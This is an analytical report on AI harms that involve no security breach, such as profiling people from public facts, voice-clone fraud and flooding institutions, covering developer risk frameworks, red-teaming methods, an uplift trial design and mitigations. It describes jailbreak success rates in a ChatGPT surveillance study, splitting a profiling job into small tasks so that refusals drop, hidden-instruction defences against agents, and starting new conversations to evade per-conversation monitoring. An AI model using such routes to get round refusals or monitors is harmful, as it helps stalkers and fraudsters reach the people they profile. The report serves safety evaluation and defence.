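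The best reply to the scale argument is that institutions also adapt, so damage may not outpace repair. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* that the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions because of AI-written stories but eventually reopened. The US government removed the faulty question from its comment form within about two months of Marcum and Haddad's demonstration. The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026, and when it resumed, Stenberg knew of no harm from the pause. Schmitz and colleagues conclude from past surges that governments' responses will probably stop most floods.

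These responses have drawbacks. The quickest ones, such as fees and limits on requests, also keep out people with genuine claims. Stenberg decided against charging for reports partly for this reason. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that curl has handled minor flaws in public since October 2026 so that more people can help. Working in public gives attackers slightly longer to exploit each flaw before a fix reaches users.

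Adaptation is also much less reassuring about state surveillance, because a government that profiles its critics may be getting what it wants, while a magazine that receives too many stories wants to solve the problem. Privacy International found that the UK exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its AI rules.

Attributing gradual changes to AI is difficult even where there are good records. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share filed by people without lawyers was rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and afterwards it rose by about three. The timing fits AI well, but Cohen-Sasson could not observe who had used it. In the two categories with the clearest increases, among complaints people had written without a court form, only about 14% more than expected looked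 AI-written.

This rise isn't obviously harmful either. Many of the complaints that looked AI-written came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, and some of these people may have had a good case but no money for a lawyer. These complaints cited more legal authorities than the others, but courts dismissed them more often (61% versus 54%). That suggests a heavier burden on judges and disappointment for many plaintiffs.

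Schmitz and colleagues had a similar difficulty in a much wider search of 2,288 government services in 12 countries. They found 84 in which officials or another reputable source blamed AI for a surge. But they say their method cannot establish cause, and only some of the surges they charted began around the time ChatGPT appeared. A decline in public trust would be even harder to attribute to AI, because trust in governments and the news media was falling long before AI could pose as large numbers of people.

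## Do AI risk assessments cover these harms?

AI developers usually assess a new model's risks before releasing it, and several governments now tell them what to look for. Comparing these assessments with records of past harm is one way to judge whether they cover the right risks.

### What has gone wrong so far

The AI Incident Database is a non-profit collection of reports of harm and near misses involving AI. It opened in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, used the database to study how AI causes harm.

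CSET had already classified more than 200 incidents by tracing the events that led from an AI system's deployment to the damage. Hoffmann grouped the recurring patterns into six mechanisms. She then tested the mechanisms on 200 random incidents, because the first set was not a random sample and the database had grown by more than half since 2023.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
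| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that undress people in photographs |
| AI misuse | A user does harm that the developer did not intend | Forum users made cloned celebrity voices speak hateful and violent words |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes what a system does or reveals | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failures | A system makes errors, malfunctions or shows bias | Software in Arkansas miscalculated home care for disabled people |
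| Failures of human oversight | Supervisors do not catch a system's mistakes | Reviewers accepted voice-recognition results that flagged 97% of recordings of an English test |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the setting where someone uses it | Scheduling software gave Starbucks staff unpredictable hours |

Only one of the six mechanisms is about attacks on systems, and even that one includes jailbreaking, which usually involves no breach. Hoffmann found that most of the recorded attacks took place in experiments and did no real-world harm. The call to Ana's father would count as AI misuse.

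Some of the examples also resemble the floods described in the previous section. TikTok lets anyone report a post, and trolls reported minority creators' posts so often that automated moderation removed them. In Chicago, a gunfire detector led to about 70 police dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers took longer to reach people who had called for help.

Most of the 200 randomly chosen incidents were unintentional. AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200, or 44.5%. In another 48, the harm was deliberate, but Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built the system to do harm or misused an ordinary one. That distinction matters for prevention because the first case calls for action against a developer and the second for action against a user. Some incidents involved several mechanisms, so the shares do not add up to 100%.

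An earlier study, done in 2024 by researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, looked only at deliberate misuse. It reviewed about 200 media reports of generative AI misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. Most cases relied on widely available capabilities and needed little technical skill, and few involved attacks on the models themselves. Faking a human likeness was especially common. The study predates the AI agents that can now research a stranger for a few dollars.

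Both studies depend largely on what journalists report. Hoffmann warns that the database favours attention-grabbing incidents and can't easily capture harm that isn't a distinct event. Aggregation is probably under-reported for both reasons. A woman may never learn that a stalker has compiled a profile of her, and if he turns up at her door, she may not know that AI helped him find her address. The records are good evidence that AI often does harm without a breach, but they can't show which kind of breach-free harm is most common.

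### What developers and governments look for

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on its models' most dangerous capabilities, tracked four risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. A persuasion rating above "medium" could therefore have stopped a release.

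The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still applied the framework to a forthcoming model, Astra.

OpenAI has since covered persuasion again in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The framework explains how the company complies with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. It lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk, which includes influence operations and election interference. It describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but sets none for manipulation and calls the company's approach to it "exploratory".

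Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. Two months later, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared company policies and listed harmful manipulation among DeepMind's risks but not OpenAI's.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical level of manipulative ability. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The level is exploratory, but DeepMind does test for manipulation, using experiments with human participants that measure how readily a model tries to manipulate people and whether it succeeds (Google DeepMind, 2026).

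Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers catastrophic risks, such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic (2026) reports that it assesses harmful manipulation under a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. It also tests its models for uses that its Usage Policy forbids, including fraud.

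OpenAI and Anthropic both leave manipulation out of the main list of risks in their voluntary policies but include it in the documents they wrote for regulators. This suggests that regulation has led them to assess a wider range of risks, although they might have added manipulation anyway.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) helps developers of general-purpose AI show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a sample safety framework that covers the code's four main risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Unlike OpenAI's framework, the sample defines tiers for every risk, including manipulation.

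Under METR's sample, developers also look for other risks specific to a model. One of the code's aims is to protect the rights in the EU's Charter, which include privacy and the protection of personal data. A developer could therefore decide to assess aggregation, but it is not one of the four main risks.

NIST's generative AI profile, voluntary guidance from July 2024, is broader. The twelve risks it lists include threats to data privacy, unreliable information and abusive content. It warns that a model may correctly infer sensitive facts about someone by combining information from different sources (aggregation). It also discusses deepfakes and disinformation. The profile suggests actions for organisations but sets no capability level at which a developer should withhold a model.

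### Which harms the documents cover

In this table, "measured" means the developer describes a test for the harm. "Mentioned" means the document, or a page describing the company's assessments, names the harm without describing a test. "Absent" means the harm is not among the listed risks. The OpenAI column combines its two frameworks, the Anthropic column its policy and its description of other assessments, and the EU column covers only the code's four main risks.

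| Harm | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | EU code | NIST profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
| Impersonation | Absent | Absent | Mentioned, as fraud | Absent | Mentioned |
| Persuasion | Mentioned | Measured | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Flooding an institution | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Flooding is covered even less than aggregation, which is the least covered of the three main kinds of harm without a breach. OpenAI's definition of manipulation includes coordinated campaigns that undermine democratic processes, so it might cover thousands of fake comments to a public agency. It would not cover the many vulnerability reports that exhausted curl's maintainers.

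OpenAI does consider aggregation when the facts concern weapons. The lowest tier for chemical, biological and nuclear risks in its framework includes a model that "Aggregates publicly available information within distinct domains". The company has no equivalent scale for a model that combines public facts about a person.

The privacy commitments Anthropic describes also leave out people like Ana, who typed nothing into the chatbot that researched her family. The commitments let customers keep their rights to what they type, export their data and opt out of having it used in training.

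A harm missing from the table may still get attention elsewhere in a company. Google DeepMind notes that Google has other safety practices for risks outside its framework. Broader security taxonomies may eventually help too, but *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) found that neither MITRE's ATLAS nor the lists from the security group OWASP covered harmful content. The same report introduced a rival framework and gave it full marks in every category.

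### How the selection rules exclude them

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Aggregation is left out, although it seems to meet several of these criteria. Researchers have measured it by comparing an AI agent with professional investigators. It may also count as new, because OpenAI's definition includes harm that nobody could previously have done at the same scale or cost, and the agent matched the investigators at a small fraction of their price. The harm can be hard to undo, since a stalker who has learned an address cannot be made to forget it. But one person's exposure falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and a risk that fails any one criterion is excluded.

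In this framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. All losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025, whether or not AI was involved, came to about $21 billion, roughly a tenth of $200 billion.

The newer OpenAI framework sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but these must come from "a single incident". AI-related complaints to the FBI in 2025 averaged about $40,000 in losses, and even the whole year's complaints totaled less than $1 billion. OpenAI introduces its figures with "including", so it could treat smaller harms as severe, but the definition doesn't require it to.

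A per-incident threshold can also rank a smaller harm above a larger one. If a voice-cloning fraud takes $1,000 from each of two million people, it does $2 billion of damage, more than a single attack on a payment system that costs $1.5 billion, yet only the attack passes the threshold. Grok's sexualised images would barely count, because most of the harm to the people shown was neither death nor financial loss.

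Google DeepMind's framework gives no figure for severe harm, and its manipulation level allows for harm that builds up over many interactions. It could therefore cover slow harms more easily than OpenAI's framework, depending on what Google DeepMind considers severe.

The focus on the most advanced models excludes harms from less advanced systems. According to the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models on the EU market, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the time. A small company that sells voice cloning would probably fall outside it. Hoffmann found that a system's capabilities are only weakly related to the risk of harm, and many of her examples involve software that does a single job.

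An old capability can also become more harmful when a company makes it easier to use. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment of a released model only if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs much better, and the change could undermine the company's earlier case that the risks were acceptable. But the flood of altered photographs on X followed a new feature that made an old ability easier to use. OpenAI's rules do cover significant new features, but only if they might push a model past one of the company's existing thresholds.

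Developers also assess their own models, whereas a fraudster can combine products from several companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do give models additional software and tools during tests, to approximate what a determined user could achieve. But a test at the chatbot company would show that its assistant is good at searching the web, and a test at the cloning company would show that its cloned voice is realistic. Neither test would show what happens when a fraudster uses both products to deceive a father over the phone.

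The choice of baseline can hide the combined effect of many products. Google DeepMind measures the harm a model could add against a world without generative AI, which captures what the whole technology contributes. But when deciding whether to release a model, it also considers what other public models can do. If those models are equally capable and poorly protected, each developer can conclude that its own release adds little, as in the earlier example of ten voice-cloning companies. OpenAI also allows itself to relax safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

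Assessing each use of AI in its setting would avoid some of these problems. Hoffmann recommends consulting the people affected through impact assessments, such as the fundamental rights assessment in the EU's AI Act. An assessment could help when an employer buys scheduling software, but the man who called Ana's father would not have done one.

### Should developers leave persuasion to monitoring?

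OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only risks of severe harm, and the company removed persuasion because it judged that the risk did not meet the criteria. It added that many problems with persuasion need a society-wide response. According to its announcement, OpenAI still restricts use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse such as influence operations. It also supports laws on recording where digital content came from. In 2026, it argued that monitoring a model after release may address manipulation better than testing the model beforehand.

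Google DeepMind tests for manipulation, but it recommends against costly extra security for models that reach its critical level for manipulation, because it expects the harm to develop slowly and thinks society could defend itself. Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

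Developers have a good practical reason to rely partly on monitoring. Hoffmann points out that models lack the context to recognise malicious intent, so safeguards that stop them writing phishing emails will probably stop them writing some ordinary emails too. Persuasion presents the same problem, because the same ability lets a model talk people into or out of a conspiracy theory. A developer can learn more about intent by watching how an account behaves over several weeks.

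The experiments on political persuasion also partly support OpenAI's position. Conversations with AI changed opinions, but much of the effect on policy views faded within months, and nobody has shown that AI persuasion caused harm close to what the company defines as severe.

Fortune reports that safety experts were divided over the 2025 changes overall, with some praising the clearer categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the rule that a risk must meet all five criteria before OpenAI tracks it. He was "definitely not okay with" the removal of persuasion, and argued that developers should track the risk even when it also needs a wider response. He also believes that defending only against threats one can describe in detail is "doomed", although this comment was mainly about AI systems that act and copy themselves without human control.

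Monitoring has limits that support his case. It starts only after release, and it does not cover models that people run on their own computers. It may also miss harmful use that looks ordinary. For example, a request to find a physiotherapist's clinic could come from a patient or from the man planning to rob her father.

Monitoring also doesn't hold back a release the way a threshold can. Under OpenAI's framework, the company cannot release a model that reaches "High" in a tracked category until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Persuasion results no longer trigger that rule. OpenAI can still ban accounts or add safeguards, but it has not publicly committed to a level of persuasiveness at which it would delay a release.

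The critics have the better argument about measurement. Google DeepMind's experiments and the academic studies show that developers can measure persuasion before release, and publishing the results would let outsiders see whether models are becoming more persuasive. Blocking a model simply because it is persuasive is harder to justify, since good tutors and doctors also need to persuade people. A threshold would have to specify the setting and the harm, as Google DeepMind tries to do in its own.

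This debate has largely left out aggregation. OpenAI's original four categories did not include it, so the company never had to explain removing it. A developer could start assessing aggregation by comparing each new model with private investigators, recording how many questions about a consenting volunteer the model answers correctly and how much that costs.

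## How can a red team test for a harm that uses only permitted actions?

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as someone who would use it to cause harm. Red teams for AI models usually try to get an answer that the developer has forbidden. A developer that wanted to compare its model with private investigators would need a different test.

### Two different tests

A red team can test for harm without a breach by comparing what people can achieve with the model, while it follows its rules, to what they can achieve without it. The difference is called uplift. In a jailbreak test, the tester instead sends the model requests it ought to refuse, often disguised or reworded, and measures the attack success rate, which is the share the model answers.

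A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. The chatbot in Ana's case could have resisted every jailbreak in a test and still have saved the stranger hours of work. A successful jailbreak may also produce nothing useful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a request for fake news with a silly headline about a pizza-powered Tesla. A grader that checks only for refusal phrases would count this as a successful attack.

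Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm. They then gave the same 1,040 responses from two models to eight automated graders. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader. One grader flagged 32 apparent refusals as harmful, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons.

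Some of this disagreement arises because graders confuse whether the model did what the request asked with whether the output could hurt anyone. In Ana's case, the chatbot did everything the stranger asked, and no single answer could have hurt anyone. The harm came later, when he combined the answers and made a phone call.

### Six ordinary requests

The stranger's work can be split into five requests to a chatbot and one to a voice-cloning service:

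| Request | Who else might make it | What the stranger gets |
|---|---|---|
| List the physiotherapists at a clinic | A new patient | Ana's full name and town |
| Find a talk she gave | A conference organiser | A recording of her voice |
| Find public birthday greetings to members of her family | An old family friend | Her father's name |
| Find a club member's phone number in a newsletter | Another member | Her father's number |
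| Check whether she is away this week | A patient who wants an appointment | A reason why she can't visit in person |
| Read out a text in an uploaded voice | A patient who is losing her own voice | The call |

A grader who scored each request separately would find nothing wrong. Reading the whole conversation would help, because few people need all five facts from the chatbot. But the stranger could start a new conversation for each request, and the chatbot's developer would never see the sixth.

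Even a complete record may not reveal a user's purpose. Like a stalker, a journalist checking whether a mayor's relatives own land near a new road would ask for names, addresses and family ties.

Chen and colleagues' profiling experiment suggests that a model's refusals can depend heavily on how the work is divided. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every profiling request in its "deep research" mode, which plans and writes a whole report. When the researchers used the same model inside their own agent, which splits the job into small tasks such as writing search queries and rating the results, it refused in only about 3% of runs. Splitting the job may not explain the whole difference, because Google's finished product may have safeguards that the underlying model lacks. But a red team that tested only the single large request would have concluded that Gemini did not profile people.

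### ChatGPT as a surveillance assistant

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested 110 requests for surveillance help on the public ChatGPT website between March and May 2026. The requests fell into seven categories: physical infrastructure such as camera networks, targeting individuals, writing surveillance code, disinformation and censorship, inferring private traits, automated monitoring, and combinations of these. Half were plain requests, and half used jailbreak techniques such as presenting the task as fiction.

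ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 jailbreak-style ones (73%). When the researchers added a standard jailbreak text before each of the 22 unsuccessful plain requests, eight succeeded. ChatGPT helped least with disinformation (8 of 18 requests) and most with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12).

Some responses combined a refusal with an answer. For example, ChatGPT declined to describe how to suppress political dissidents, then explained how a surveillance system would identify protest organisers. In four cases, it stated a refusal but supplied code anyway. HarmBench, a widely used automated grader, marked all four as harmless. The grader was not entirely wrong, because three of the four offered much safer code than the request asked for, but a simple count of answers and refusals can't represent a response that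 contains both.

Hussain developed the study's requests by trying them on ChatGPT, so the percentages describe only this set, not how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. One person labelled the responses, each request ran once in each condition, and the website did not show which version of the model was answering. The plain and jailbreak-style requests described different tasks, so the gap between 60% and 73% doesn't measure the effect of jailbreaking.

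Some of the requests also involve a breach. Hidden microphones in an apartment block, for instance, record conversations that nobody has permission to hear. Profiling a named person from public records involves no breach, and ChatGPT described how to do that too.

The most important omission is a comparison with ordinary web search. Hussain accepts that much of the material is probably available elsewhere, and argues that ChatGPT adds risk by combining it and adapting it to the user's situation. That is plausible, but only a test with a comparison group could show how much risk it adds.

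Other benchmarks avoid ambiguous requests. According to Hussain, SocialHarmBench has 585 requests, including a surveillance category, and leaves out any that could plausibly be innocent. This rule makes the results easier to score, but it would also exclude all six of the stranger's requests.

### What red teams usually look for

Red-teaming grew out of Prussian war games and later became a way to question an organisation's plans. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI companies have narrowed it to finding flaws in individual models and overlook how models interact with users and affect the outside world.

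An earlier review, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), found the same problem in practice. It examined 104 research papers and six exercises, including those for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Many exercises had vague goals, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, and testers with little time sometimes kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

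Testers' instructions also limit what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks, varying the instructions given to an AI attacker. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. They conclude, "Risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery". A team told to collect forbidden answers will not report a permitted answer that could help someone rob a family.

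*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that red teams may also miss simpler ways to do the same harm. A team might spend a week tricking a chatbot into writing a fraudulent script and not notice that a scammer could write one in two minutes without the chatbot.

Microsoft's red team has done more than most to test for ordinary misuse. Its paper *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from a possible harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The team also plays ordinary users who mean no harm, whom most safety research ignores.

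In one operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues connected a language model to speech software and built an automated phone scammer, which is close to Ana's case. But they began by jailbreaking the model, and identified the weakness as "Insufficient LLM safety training". This diagnosis would not help the cloning company, whose product did what it was supposed to do. The operation also showed that such a system could work, but did not measure how many people it would fool. They leave open how to test for persuasion.

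A red team could give people a realistic goal and measure whether AI helps them reach it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes a review of a public red-teaming event, which concluded that the practice "cannot effectively assess and mitigate the harms" of AI in society. That conclusion is fair about tests that collect forbidden answers, but too pessimistic about red-teaming as a whole.

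### A protocol for the first half of Ana's case

Biologists have run tests like this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. They randomly assigned each person to use the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The protocol below adapts this design to the stranger's research on Ana's family, with invented figures for the goal and budget.

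1. **Choose the actor and subject.** The red team takes both from its threat model. Here the actor is a stranger with ordinary computer skills, and the subject is an adult with a close relative he could telephone.
2. **Recruit people for both roles.** Subjects and their relatives agree to the investigation and write down the correct answers in advance. Testers play the stranger and promise not to contact anyone they research.
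3. **Fix a goal and a budget.** Each tester has two hours and €20 to find a relative's name and phone number, and one current fact that would make a call believable. The team registers these rules publicly before it starts.
4. **Assign testers at random.** One group, or arm, uses the web without AI. Another uses the web and the AI system, in a version that stays the same throughout. If the system refuses a request, testers can reword it, as the stranger would.
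5. **Score the results blind.** Subjects mark each fact as true or false and rate how much harm it could do. Judges then decide whether the tester reached the goal, without knowing which arm the tester was in.
6. **Report uplift and cost.** The team publishes the difference in success rates, the uncertainty around it, and the time and money spent per attempt.

A third arm using rival companies' AI products would let the team measure uplift over those products as well as over no AI.

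Keeping AI out of the internet arm is difficult. Search engines now include AI answers, and participants may use a chatbot at home or swap tips, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's computers and network, but four of the 76 people in the internet arm still reported using them occasionally.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points out that there is no placebo for AI, so testers cannot be blinded to whether they have it. The judges can be blinded, but only if someone first copies every tester's findings into the same form, since a chatbot's prose would be easy to recognise.

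The team should also record partial progress. In the biology trial, AI did not help more people finish the main sequence of tasks, but a larger share of the group using AI reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. For Ana's family, finding the father's name but not his number would count as partial progress.

The time per attempt matters as much as the success rate because a stranger who spends less time on each family can try more of them, as in the earlier uplift calculation.

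The second half of the case, the phone call, needs a different experiment because it would be unethical to test it by stealing from a real father. Researchers could give consenting families €50 each and warn them that someone may try to persuade them to hand it over during the next three months. Some families would then get a call in a relative's cloned voice, with that relative's permission, and others would get a call from a person claiming to be a friend. The warning would make the families more suspicious, so the success rates would probably be lower than in real life.

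### How many testers?

A small trial can easily miss a real effect. The *Statistical primer* on sample size gives a formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄:

**People per arm = [1.960 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.960 sets the significance level at 5%, so if AI made no difference, about one trial in 20 would still appear to show one. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so a trial would detect a real difference of the expected size four times out of five.

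If AI raises success from 20% to 30%, the average is 25%. The first part of the sum is 1.960 × √0.375, or 1.200, and the second is 0.842 × √0.37, or 0.512. They add up to 1.712, whose square is 2.93. Dividing by 0.1², or 0.01, gives about 293 people per arm, or nearly 600 in total.

The number changes quickly with the size of the effect:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Significance level | People per arm |
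|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 62 |
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 293 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5% | 498 |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 1,094 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 5% | About 23,500 |

The third row uses the stricter level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends for new claims about cause and effect. The last row could describe a fraud that succeeds once in a thousand calls. Doubling that rate would give a fraudster who makes a million calls about a thousand more successes, but few red teams could run enough trials to detect the change.

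In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues overestimated the success rates. They expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish the main sequence, which called for about 75 people in each arm. Only 6.6% of the internet arm and 5.2% of the AI arm finished. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A red team should therefore run a pilot first, and make the task easier or the trial larger if almost nobody succeeds.

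The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 586 testers investigated the same 30 subjects, the team would learn a lot about those 30 people and much less about everyone else. The team would do better to recruit 293 subjects and assign two testers to each, one with AI and one without.

The best order is to watch a few testers first and then run the large trial on what they did. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, concludes instead that uplift studies should aim for a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour, and that seeking statistical power "does not make sense". That is reasonable for early research, because watching ten testers work could reveal a route to the father that nobody had put in the threat model. But ten testers can't show whether success rises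 from 20% to 30%, and a company deciding whether to release a product needs to know roughly how much harm it would add.

### Consent, danger and time

Ana can consent to being investigated herself, but she can't consent for her father or cousin. The protocol requires consent from the relative testers look for, but they will also come across other people. The team can delete those people's details after scoring, although the testers will already have read them. Forbidding testers to look at relatives would protect more people, but it would remove from the test the step that made the fraud possible.

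The test can also hurt the people who agreed to it. A subject may discover that a stranger can find their home address in 20 minutes, so the team should share the findings privately and help remove what it can. Testers could misuse what they learn, which is a good reason to have them work only on the study's computers. Spending hours thinking like an abuser can also harm the testers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting them stop when they need to.

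Feffer and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that nobody can interpret a red team's results without seeing its instructions, but publishing detailed instructions for finding a stranger's relatives would help fraudsters. Security researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. That doesn't work here, because there may never be a fix. Hong and colleagues asked a board of outside experts to assess the risks before they published. A red team could do the same, and could release the goal, budget and scores to everyone and the testers' search records only to researchers it has vetted.

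Volunteers also differ from the people most at risk, as they did in the earlier profiling experiments. Chen and colleagues chose 30 computer scientists partly because academics have large, easily checked public records, which also make them unusually easy to profile. The red team could recruit people with different amounts of public information and report results for each group separately, but it would still have to guess about people who avoid all studies.

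The testers are also unrepresentative of the people who cause these harms. A student paid by the hour has less reason to persist than a fraudster who keeps the money he takes. A bonus for success would help, but no bonus would make a tester as persistent as an abuser who has spent years on one victim.

Slow harms are the hardest to test. A companion chatbot might have to flatter someone for a year before they trust it with their savings, and a two-hour task would not reveal this. A year-long trial could detect the change, but the product would probably change before the trial ended. Even during the eight-week biology trial, participants received two new models. A team could keep the old version running for the study, but most people would be using a different one by the time the team had a result.

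## What reduces these harms when there is nothing to patch?

The fraud against Ana's family exploited no flaw that a company could repair. But the stranger needed a phone number, a copied voice, a believable story and a willing payer. Taking away any one of these would have stopped him, unless he could easily replace it.

### Taking facts off the web

Removing the father's phone number from the old club newsletter would help Ana's family most. The stranger could have found Ana's name or town on many pages, but perhaps only the newsletter showed how to reach her father.

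Asking sites to remove personal information can work. Chen and colleagues, whose agent profiled people for under $3 each, showed volunteers which pages exposed them and helped some of them send erasure requests. Sites removed the original pages, and copies elsewhere came down too, though the researchers don't report how many requests failed. All the volunteers had said these pages were out of their control, so the precise list and the help with requests probably made the removals possible.

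Leaving a page up and trying to confuse the AI does not work. Chen and colleagues tested hidden instructions for an agent to ignore its task, false facts for it to collect, and both together. Across four models, none of these defences succeeded more than 0.23% of the time.

Publishers can also remove clues before anyone looks for them. Chen and colleagues suggest that websites strip hidden data from uploaded files, stop linking a person's profiles automatically, and print initials where a full name isn't necessary. One version of their agent collected 49 PDFs, 15 of which revealed their author in the file's properties, and seven of 49 images still carried details such as the camera model or location. The researchers did not test whether these changes would make profiles less accurate. Some would also defeat the purpose of publishing, since patients need to know their physiotherapist's name.

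### Data brokers

Data brokers hold facts that a family could not find by searching page by page. For *Let My Data Go* (2026), van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues sent deletion requests in the names of invented people to 322 brokers registered in California. Only 97 reported a result, although state law requires an answer within 45 days. Some of the others may have thought the confirmation page on their website was enough. Sending the requests took a computer science student about 25 hours. Three brokers then began sending marketing emails to the invented people.

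Some companies will send the requests for a fee. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 customers of four such services. On average, the services removed 48.2% of the records they found, but only 41.1% of the records they found were about the customer. If the services were equally likely to remove right and wrong records, only about 20 of every 100 records they found would be both about the customer and removed. In a 2024 Consumer Reports test on 13 people-search sites, the best two of seven services did better, with success rates of 65% and 68%.

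California now lets residents send one request to every registered broker through a free state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August 2026. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that over 550,000 people had signed up by early October, and that at least 100 brokers had deleted information about 70% of them. The deletion figures come from the brokers themselves, and in the study by van Kempen and colleagues a few brokers claimed to have deleted data about a person who had never existed.

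Brokers have a strong reason to comply because the fines are $200 per request per day, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. A broker that ignored 550,000 valid requests could in principle owe $110 million for each day of delay. But DROP is open only to current California residents, and brokers may keep information from public records. DROP also does not apply to a clinic, a cousin or a club, so it would not have removed any of the pages the stranger used.

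### What AI companies can do

An AI company could tell its model to refuse to profile people. Chen and colleagues added such an instruction to four models and tested each one on their agent's four main stages, which include extracting facts from a page and drawing conclusions from them. The instruction blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and stage. The exception was GPT-4o's reasoning stage, where it stopped 6.88% of attempts. The instruction might have worked better if the developers had trained the models to refuse, and newer models may behave differently.

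Refusals also disappeared when the models became more useful to a stalker. Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of plain requests for a profile when it had no web search and knew almost nothing about the people involved, but it refused none when it could search.

Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting attempts to identify anonymous users, because their method consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which millions of people ask AI models to do every day. The researchers suggest that platforms limit how fast anyone can request user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk downloads. These measures would hinder someone who wants to compare a name with 89,000 accounts, but not the stranger, who opened a handful of pages.

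Someone who starts a new conversation for each request can evade monitoring that reviews each conversation separately. *Magnet* (2026) argues that monitoring should instead track what a user has gradually become able to do across all their conversations.

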